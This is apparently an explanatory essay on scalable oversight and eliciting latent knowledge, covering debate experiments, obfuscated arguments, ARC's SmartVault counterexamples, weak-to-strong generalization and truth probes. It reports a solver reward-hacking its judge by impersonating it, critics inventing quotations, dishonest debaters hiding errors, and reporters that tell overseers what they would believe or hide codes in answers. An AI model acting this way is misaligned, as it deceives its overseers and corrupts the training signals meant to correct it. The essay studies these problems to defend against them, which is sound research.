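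The debaters left out many other arguments, such as the heat in Bali. But if the losing debater is skilled and chose its best argument, its defeat is evidence that the others would have failed too. The judge could therefore have far fewer claims to check. If every claim rests on two others, an argument 20 levels deep has more than a million claims at the bottom, while a debate that follows one path through it shows the judge about 20. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how much of a transcript the judge must inspect, and concludes that a few human judgements can be enough to oversee complex tasks.

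All this depends on the judge responding to good arguments. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may amplify the judge's existing strengths and biases. It would make judges more accurate if they correct a bias when someone points it out, but more biased if they welcome arguments for the bias. Debate might then do harm if the judge's ability is below some threshold, though the paper presents this only as an intuition.

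### Experiments with debate

Many early experiments gave the debaters a story that the judge could not read, and let them quote from it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate with a hidden text helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments may therefore have come from the quotations, which supplied missing evidence, rather than from better checking of arguments.

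*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on the hidden-text task by having a model argue against itself. The researchers first trained a better judge. An earlier AI judge had agreed with a lone adviser about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work. Debate was the only method tested in which the new judge's accuracy rose significantly as the arguing model became stronger.

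Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, a stronger model proposed and criticised answers, and a weaker one, which could see the whole problem, judged them. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The researchers scored the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averaged the two scores, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised this average by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Accepting wrong answers is the error that does the most damage in training, as with overly generous checkers.

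The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its claims without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with less computation.

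Those experiments left the models unchanged, but a judge used in training has to withstand a policy that is learning to exploit its errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that solved mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

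Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or another participant, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near the peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers who lack correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has begun to fall.

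The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge, unlike the extra rounds in Elasky's experiments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

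Carro and colleagues tested people as judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides of each debate. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most of the public, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the subject. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side took three short turns, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, where one AI system argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

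This is good evidence that a debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time. A training signal that is wrong on more than 40% of hard questions still contains many errors for a human simulator to copy. The result also did not carry over reliably to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

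Several judges can do better than one if they make different mistakes. A weighted vote among the human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the group methods significantly helped the AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) suggests a likely reason. Errors in repeated votes from the same AI judge had correlations of about 0.66 to 0.97, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. By a standard formula, n votes with correlation ρ are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so seven votes with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either.

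### People with AI assistants

AI assistants can also help people judge without a debate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

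Showing people search results and quotations for those sentences raised it further, to 91.3%. When the assistant also displayed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. Once people had gained experience, the evidence alone no longer helped, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem on a larger set of tasks, with 416 people and 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans. A model assisted people either by suggesting three possible answers with reasons, or by dividing the task into parts and filling in those it was confident about.

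| Assistance | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Task divided into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Dividing the task made people slightly more accurate overall, but much less likely to be right where the AI was wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational, so the assistance may not have caused all of the difference. If it did, assisted judgements are less reliable in the cases where developers most need a human to disagree with the AI. A policy that shares the assistant's mistakes would then earn reward for them, even though evaluators were more accurate on average.

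People and the AI models still made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of the items, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. The many automatic rules tested for choosing between them did no better, on average, than the more accurate of the two.

### Arguments too long to check

Better judges and assistants might fix many of these failures, but debate has a more basic problem. Irving and colleagues proved that, in principle, a judge with limited computing power can use a debate to settle problems far harder than it could solve alone. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater, with limited computing power, may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

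Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, encountered this problem in debates between people about physics. They had already found remedies for several other tricks. For instance, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so they let the opponent question a copy of the debater who had not seen the rest of the debate. They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments.

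To build one, the dishonest debater picks a claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if their answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that this claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds the argument almost certainly contains a mistake, but neither debater knows where.

A simplified example uses the large number RSA-2048. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater can deny that it has such factors by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent could always tell which one only if they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not expect this trick to fool a judge, since the two sides' arguments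 look so different. In their physics debates, they found the honest and dishonest arguments harder to tell apart.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check 20. If the opponent cannot say where to look, the judge has a 2% chance of finding the error. The other 98% of the time, the argument looks the same to the judge as an honest one with no errors. Debaters could write out every step for an automatic checker, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a human could follow may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

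Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the judge to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They doubt that such arguments cover many important decisions. Experts' confidence is often justified by long experience that they could not break down into steps a layperson can check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reply with different rules. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller claims. An estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

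Under the older rules, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument, but here he only has to give sensible probabilities, and Alice has to show that one of them is wrong. If she has hidden a mistake that she cannot find herself, she does not know which probability to attack, so on average she gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this using not much more computation than Alice.

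An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the conclusion much. Suppose a conclusion depends on all of 100 independent steps being true. If Bob lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to 0.99^100, or about 37%. The same change would hardly affect an argument that needs only most of 100 independent tests to pass. In the engineer's case, Alice would have to supply enough tests to be convincing even if a few turned out to be unreliable.

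The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is honest. This protects the judge from obfuscation, but Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to recognise long arguments that are correct, and the protocol does not provide one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which the current version corrects. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a new protocol and proved that, among protocols that use human judgement only by asking for answers, no other does better on problems with sufficiently stable breakdowns.

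These theorems assume that human answers to the smallest questions are correct and that the debaters play close to their best, which training might not achieve. If people consistently misjudge one of the small claims, a debate can narrow the dispute to that claim and still produce the wrong verdict.

### What perfect assistance would leave unsolved

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues set these difficulties aside by assuming that debate or amplification works as well as anyone could hope. They ask whether better labels would then stop the SmartVault's reporter from becoming a human simulator. They consider three ways of producing these labels and find a counterexample to each.

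In the simplest scheme, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool human observers, and then labels the video themselves. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer happens to check for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes the diamond is safe. The operator labels it as gone, so a reporter that simulates the observer earns less reward than the direct translator.

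The counterexample is the expert-like reporter mentioned earlier, which would check for all 100 flaws and find the one the operator used. This reporter only has to catch the operator's tricks whenever the predictor does. It doesn't have to compute every consequence of what people know, which would be impossible. It then matches the labels as well as a direct translator does. It fails later, when the vault's AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

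The next scheme uses AI assistants to teach people such facts. An operator who has learned about the transistors can tamper with the camera in that way and label the result correctly. This example exposes a reporter limited to what people knew before. Christiano and colleagues call this learning process "doing science", which includes everything from reading a book to running experiments.

The objection is that people may need far more computation than the predictor to gain the same knowledge. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to its parameters so that its forecasts become more accurate, while people learn through explanations and experiments. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, and a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train. A solution can add only a little to the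 computation the original system needs, so assisted people might never catch up with the predictor. A reporter that uses the best concepts they could learn within that limit would fit all their labels and still miss tampering that depends on something only the predictor has learned.

The last scheme, imitative generalisation, is meant to give people the benefits of gradient descent. It trains an AI system to predict what forecasts a person would make after adopting each of many possible changes to their model of the world, then searches for the change that gives the most accurate forecasts. People adopt that change, use their new understanding to operate the vault, and label the results. If the search works, the effort of explaining things no longer makes people fall behind.

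But the model that predicts best may not include concepts like diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the footage and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the code of a simulation we live in. We would still have to work out which parts of it correspond to us and our belongings. The reporter was supposed to overcome this same ontology mismatch.

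Each of these counterexamples is less ordinary than the one before. It is easy to imagine an observer missing a software flaw, but nobody has shown that a predictor's best model would discard familiar objects. The schemes therefore make progress, even though none meets the worst-case standard. The counterexamples also show why better assistance alone cannot solve the problem. In each one, some reporter agrees with the most informed labels available and fails where even those labels would be wrong.

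### Whether a small gap is good enough

A developer can reasonably reply that a small gap between the judgements and the truth may not matter. If an assisted judge catches nearly every mistake that today's systems can make, a simulator of that judge is nearly as useful as the intended model. The remaining mistakes may be minor, and developers can reject plans that even assisted people don't understand. Developers could then rely on these systems for some time without knowing whether they had trained the simulator or the intended model.

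The harder the system searches, the smaller the gap must be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better assistance cuts the share of plans that fool the judge from one in a thousand to one in a million. A system that considers 100 plans then has a 0.01% chance of finding one that fools the judge, down from about 10%. But a system that considers ten million plans will still find about ten that fool the judge, and if they look better than honest plans, it will choose one.

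Kenton and colleagues argue that debate could keep up with stronger systems because the critic improves along with the policy. Their experiment supports this over one training run on mathematics. Elasky and colleagues cite less encouraging evidence from a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which compared four kinds of oversight in games between stronger and weaker models. Debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger.

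Developers would also have to measure the gap. Kenton's team could tell when the judge was fooled because they had the correct answers. For tasks without known answers, developers can plant errors and count how many the judge misses, though crude errors may give false reassurance, as the crude fakes did in the SmartVault.

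## Making training prefer honest answers

Better judges reduce the number of cases in which a human simulator goes wrong, but there are still cases nobody can label correctly. A third family of proposals keeps the same labels and tries to make training produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator when both fit the labels equally well.

The simplest way to create a preference is to add a regulariser to the loss:

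total loss = question-answering loss + λ · penalty

λ is the weight on the penalty. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always be larger for the simulator than for the translator. They considered five and found a counterexample to each.

### Five penalties

Penalising complexity might favour the translator over the human simulator, because the simulator must contain a whole model of how people think the world works, while the translator only needs to find each human concept in the predictor's state. The penalty could be applied with, for example, weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters towards zero, or early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted every detail of the data.

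However, the translator gets longer as the predictor grows, while the simulator does not. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator may be short. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translator needs more and more steps to get from those variables to the number of people in a room. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulator takes a million bits to describe and the translator takes one bit for every 100 nodes in the predictor.

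| Nodes in the predictor | Length of translator | Length of simulator | Penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Translator |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Neither |
| 1 billion | 10,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Simulator |

In general, if the simulator takes h bits and the translator takes c bits per node, they are equally long at h/c nodes. Developers could raise this number by training a separate reporter for each narrow topic, such as the location of diamonds. The translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole human model. If this made the translator 100 times shorter, the two would be equally long at ten billion nodes instead. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is unrealistic, but they think translation could already be complex for existing networks.

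**Computation time.** The simulator has to do inference in the human Bayes net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. Lookup might also be slow in a predictor with ten trillion nodes, but the translator would still benefit from the predictor's computation.

This penalty fails if reasoning in the human net is easy enough. Some inferences are hard, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, but the translator might not be able to answer such questions either. Developers would need training questions that take a lot of human reasoning but whose answers are easy to find in the predictor. Christiano and his co-authors could not rule out such a dataset, and they found this counterexample more hopeful than the earlier ones.

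**Dependence on late variables.** The predictor has to infer a theft before it can forecast what the video will show afterwards. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has inferred it. The simulator also needs the predictor's later forecast of whether the screen will rip, because people will learn of the theft only if they see that happen. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. They would also have to limit the reporter's own computation, or it could redo the predictor's work from the inputs.

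Sometimes, however, it is easier to predict what people will believe than what will happen. Suppose a very competent thief first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will go ahead with the theft only if nobody can detect it. The predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that people will think the diamond is safe. A reporter can then finish computing sooner than an honest one if it answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

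**Working with many predictors.** Christiano and colleagues suggest a penalty based on the logarithm of the number of predictors with which a reporter gives plausible answers. This would penalize the simulator more than the translator, because the simulator needs only the video and would work with any predictor that represented video in the same way. The translator might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would produce gibberish with a predictor that used those nodes differently.

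A simulator could avoid this penalty by memorising a description of its own predictor and giving nonsensical answers whenever it was attached to a different one. Memorising the description adds little complexity if it is short, and even an enormous predictor can have a short description. An example is a simulation of countless atoms that all obey the same few laws.

**Inconsistency across inputs.** People could also compare a reporter's answers in nearly identical situations. If tampering occurs in both but is visible on the video in only one, a reporter that mentions it only there is probably a simulator. To avoid detection, a simulator would have to keep its answers consistent across many situations without knowing which ones people will compare. Answering honestly might then take the least computation.

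But a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the checks. The authors suspect that this is always possible, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They are less confident that giving such answers would take less computation than translation, and call that part of their argument "very far from watertight".

At first they thought the main difficulty was finding any loss that preferred the translator. After working through the penalties, they thought several could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

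### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win without solving the problem, provided it overcame the counterexamples ARC had already listed. Most entries explored approaches ARC had also considered.

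The simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers were harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's state.

The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, a starting value from which a program generates apparently random choices. In the earlier example of the frozen picture, a person who had seen the video would put the chance of theft at 0.6%. The reporter could answer "stolen" in 0.6% of such cases, using an arbitrary feature of the predictor's state to choose which ones. Its answers would then depend on that state and would always be possible given the video, but they would be unrelated to whether anyone had taken the diamond.

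Other entrants tried to exclude random answers by rewarding a reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by hiding a code in its choice of words, or in answers that people could not check. Proposals that restricted the wording and required consistent answers made this harder, and some won prizes. But ARC could still imagine a reporter hiding the code in details that the video does not reveal, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

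Sam Marks proposed penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The world barely differs between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, but the simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe". It is hard to measure how much the world has changed, though. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding the word "not" is a small change to its state but a large change to what it represents.

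Another winning idea was to train a series of increasingly powerful predictors and adapt the reporter a little each time. The translator might be the simplest reporter for the weakest predictor, and adapting it to each later one might be easier than switching to a human simulator. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because that requires only small changes. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally new way of modelling the world. The reporter then needs an entirely new translation, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler.

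*ELK Proposal* describes a scheme that runs part of the predictor's computation through a simulated human mind. One component translates the predictor's state into human concepts, the simulated person reasons about it, and another component translates the result back. An honest translation should make the simulated person's reasoning more useful for forecasting. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, found a counterexample in which the first component passes on only what several imaginary extra cameras would show. This improves the forecasts and answers every training question correctly, but a good enough trick would fool the imaginary cameras too.

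### Making honesty pay for itself

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had worked on the case where the simulator can reuse a model of people that the system already contains. In his example, the world model takes N bits, where N is about a trillion, the rules for honest answers take another 10,000, and the instruction to look up a person's answer takes another 1,000. A preference for short descriptions then favours the simulator, which takes N + 1,000 bits in total, over honest answering, which takes N + 10,000.

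The honest model's extra bits are partly redundant, because the rules for honest answers and the model of people both contain information about how language works. Christiano wanted training to specify language once and use that information to help specify the model of people. In the first stage of his plan, training fills in half of the world model and both ways of answering. In the second, it fills in the rest of the world model, including the facts about how people use language, while requiring both ways of answering to agree on a set of reliable questions.

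This condition saves bits by ruling out most ways of completing the model. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten bits, but if only 32 of them pass some test, picking one of those takes five. In the same way, if only one possible model of people in 2^10,000 uses language correctly, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits:

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

The honest rules save as many bits as they take to specify, so the honest model's total is now the same as the simulator's. To break the tie, Christiano proposed adding questions that an ordinary labeller gets wrong and a slower, more careful process gets right. That rules out a simulator of the ordinary labeller. A simulator of the careful process would still fit the data, but if it took 2,000 bits to specify, it would need 1,000 more than the honest model. Christiano doubted that the details of the plan would work.

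Hubinger worked on the plan with him and described many problems with it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. One is that the calculation assumes the model divides neatly between the two stages without using extra bits. A more serious problem is that a bad model can use the free condition to require that one part of each training example be predictable from the rest, instead of requiring two answers to agree. This saves bits throughout the world model, and the model can still answer as a simulator. An honest model could impose both conditions, but requiring predictability may already determine much of how language works, so requiring agreement as well would save fewer bits than before.

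Hubinger considered checking for agreement on every possible input, so that the condition would reveal nothing about the training data. But people can't answer every possible question correctly, so the check has to skip questions they would not understand. If the modelled person understood nothing, the check would skip every question, so agreement would be automatic and would save no bits. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to that version of the plan. One possible repair is to check only basic facts about the world, if someone can define these without referring to the human model.

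A model could also save bits by representing people as never getting into complicated situations. If it assumes nobody will ever choose to live for a million years, it doesn't need to work out what such a person would say. Hubinger found a modified procedure that he thought would halve the benefit of this shortcut.

### What strong models learn from weak supervisors

Those arguments concern imagined networks. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested real ones at OpenAI, with a small model playing the part of the fallible human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. This is the ceiling in their main measure, the performance gap recovered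 (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a level of performance, such as accuracy. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In one experiment, AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%, supervised a newer model with a ceiling of 74.9%. The student reached 64.2%, which gives

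PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) ≈ 0.42

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a supervisor roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but more than 40% when the supervisor was close to them in size. Results were worst for reward modelling, in which the models predicted human choices between ChatGPT's answers. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people.

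They tried several ways to encourage students to disagree with bad labels. The most successful was a confidence loss, which trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own current answer:

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · student's answer

Suppose the supervisor gives a 90% probability that a statement is true, while the student leans towards "false", which counts as 0. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 ≈ 0.23, so the student moves towards its own answer. For the largest student with the weakest supervisor, training on such targets raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a related method that retrains the student on the examples where it is most confident. Both methods strengthen whatever the student already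 leans towards, so they help only if that is the truth rather than what a person would say.

### Whether students copy mistakes

The researchers knew the correct labels, so they could check what students did when the supervisor was wrong. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which means they had copied some mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the reward-modelling task often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero, as we would expect from the impossibility theorem for learnable mistakes.

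Larger students nevertheless copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, possibly because a small language model's errors are hard for another network to predict. To test how much predictability matters, the researchers compared labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of error. The student did much better than the supervisor when the errors were random, but little better when it could easily represent the supervisor's method. This agrees with the earlier calculation in bits, in which a simulator had an advantage only if the engineer's errors were predictable.

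Later theoretical work gives a similar explanation. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a framework in which a student improves on its supervisor because it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives an inequality from this line of work:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that has to be small for the result to be useful. A student that fits the labels less closely therefore has a larger guaranteed improvement. But these proofs often assume that the student can represent the truth. If it can also represent the supervisor's mistakes, as a powerful model that predicts people well can, training can reduce the misfit to zero, and the guarantee disappears.

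*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, different regularisation and early stopping as the usual explanations for a student's improvement. Greater capacity helps a student represent the truth, but can also help it represent its evaluators. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against training a strong model for too long on weak labels. Developers can choose when to stop, but without correct labels they cannot easily tell when the student has begun to learn mistakes.

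A more accurate supervisor does not necessarily train a better student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that only some of a supervisor's errors pass to the student, so the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another. An evaluator who makes many unpredictable slips could therefore be a better teacher than one who makes a few consistent mistakes. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR on an image benchmark fell steadily as the gap in ability between supervisor and student widened.

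These experiments can show whether a student simulates its weak supervisor, but not whether it simulates people. Informed people would usually answer the language benchmarks correctly, so a model that predicts what informed people would say gets the same score as one that reports what it has worked out. In the reward-modelling task, the "correct" labels are human choices, so even a PGR of 1 would show only that the student predicts human judgement well. Chess is a better test because the best move doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a strong human player may also find that move, and larger students recovered less of the gap in chess than smaller ones did.

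### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers could also avoid mistaken labels by training only on easy questions, as in the SmartVault. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles rated easy for people, then tested them on much harder puzzles, rated above 2,000. The models did no better on the hard puzzles than they had before training, and sometimes did slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though adding harder examples generally improved accuracy.

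Other results conflict. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites one study from 2024 in which training on easy data worked about as well on hard problems as training on hard data. In another study it cites, reward models generalised from easy to hard data, but models trained to produce answers did not necessarily do so. The paper's own experiments found only limited generalisation, whether from easy to hard data or from hard to easy.

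Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define difficulty. *Revisiting* measures it by how well language models do, whereas some earlier studies used human ratings. For eliciting latent knowledge, the relevant question is how hard it is for people to label an example correctly. A question about a frozen camera might be easy for the predictor and impossible for the labeller. A benchmark has to use questions with known answers, so some person or instrument must have been able to settle them.

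### Training for honesty

Developers cannot see what a model believes, so they usually train for honesty by rewarding true answers to questions they can check, and hope the model will also answer honestly when they can't check.

Some methods, called unsupervised elicitation, use no labels. They look for a pattern that true answers should have, such as consistency. If a model says that a statement and its negation are both true, at least one answer is wrong, and training can penalise the pair without anyone knowing which. But many sets of answers besides the true one are consistent. For example, a careful account of what a well-informed person believes would also rarely contradict itself.

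Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of these methods together with methods that train on easy questions. They argue that standard tests are too favourable in three ways, and they built datasets to correct for each:

- In standard tests, no other feature stands out more to the model than truth. A method that looks for the most prominent pattern may otherwise find something else.
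- The training sets contain balanced numbers of true and false answers. The confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used has a similar weakness, because it assumes that half the answers in each batch are true.
- The model can give a well-defined answer to every question, which is often not the case in practice.

No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several models, or both kinds of method, recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Canavan and colleagues think this means earlier evaluations are likely to be overoptimistic.

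The test with a feature more prominent than the truth is most relevant to the human simulator, because "what a person would say" could be such a feature. If a method finds the wrong feature, its accuracy drops wherever that feature and the truth differ. A good score would still not rule out a model that simulates people who know the answers.

### How pretraining on human text matters

A language model may already have learned the intended concept during pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of human writing, so a few weak labels could be enough to identify that concept. With five correct examples in a prompt, the largest models that Burns and colleagues tested could do many of the language tasks about as well as they could after further training.

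Pretraining could also make the experiments look better than they should. The pretraining data probably included correct human answers to similar questions, whereas a future system might have knowledge that nobody has written down. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students had learned from images without labels or human text and still outperformed AlexNet, their supervisor. This shows that supervision can bring out knowledge a model did not get from human answers, but the students had not learned to predict AlexNet's mistakes.

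The models in the main experiments had learned to predict people, not small language models, so a person's mistakes might be easier for them to copy than the weak supervisor's were. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made imitation trivial. Plain training then recovered only 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Training with the confidence loss recovered about 5% on average, compared with about 80% on the original tasks, although the recovery varied widely between tasks.

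A model may know enough about people to predict many of an evaluator's mistakes, even though real evaluators do not write them into the prompt. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this by having third graders supervise a strong model. A model pretrained on human text would have some idea of what children that age believe, so it could learn to imitate them instead of answering correctly. Adults could then check which it had learned to do.

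## Reading a model's beliefs from its internals

A model that has learned to imitate third graders may still represent the right answers in its network. The impossibility theorem applies to training that depends only on a model's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that also use the computation behind each answer. Researchers can record every number inside a network, change any of them, and repeat a question with no memory of the first attempt left in the network. The fourth family of proposals uses this access, which no human witness allows, to find out what a model represents as true, whatever its output.

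### Linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, often thousands, called activations. A probe is a small model that receives some of these numbers, but not the text, and estimates whether the text is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes a claim they are thinking about.

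Building a probe usually takes four steps:

1. Collect statements that people know to be true or false, and label them.
2. Feed each statement to the model and record the activations of its last token at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a weight for each activation, plus a constant, so that the formula below gives true statements high probabilities and false ones low probabilities.
4. Apply the same weights to the activations from new statements.

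P(true) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are activations, the w's are their weights, b is the constant, and σ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. If a layer had only two activations, and the fitted weights were 1.5 and −1 with a constant of −0.5, a statement with activations of 2 and 1 would get 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements whose activations lie further along it get higher probabilities. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large one might compute the answers itself, and they would then learn little about the model from the probe's success.

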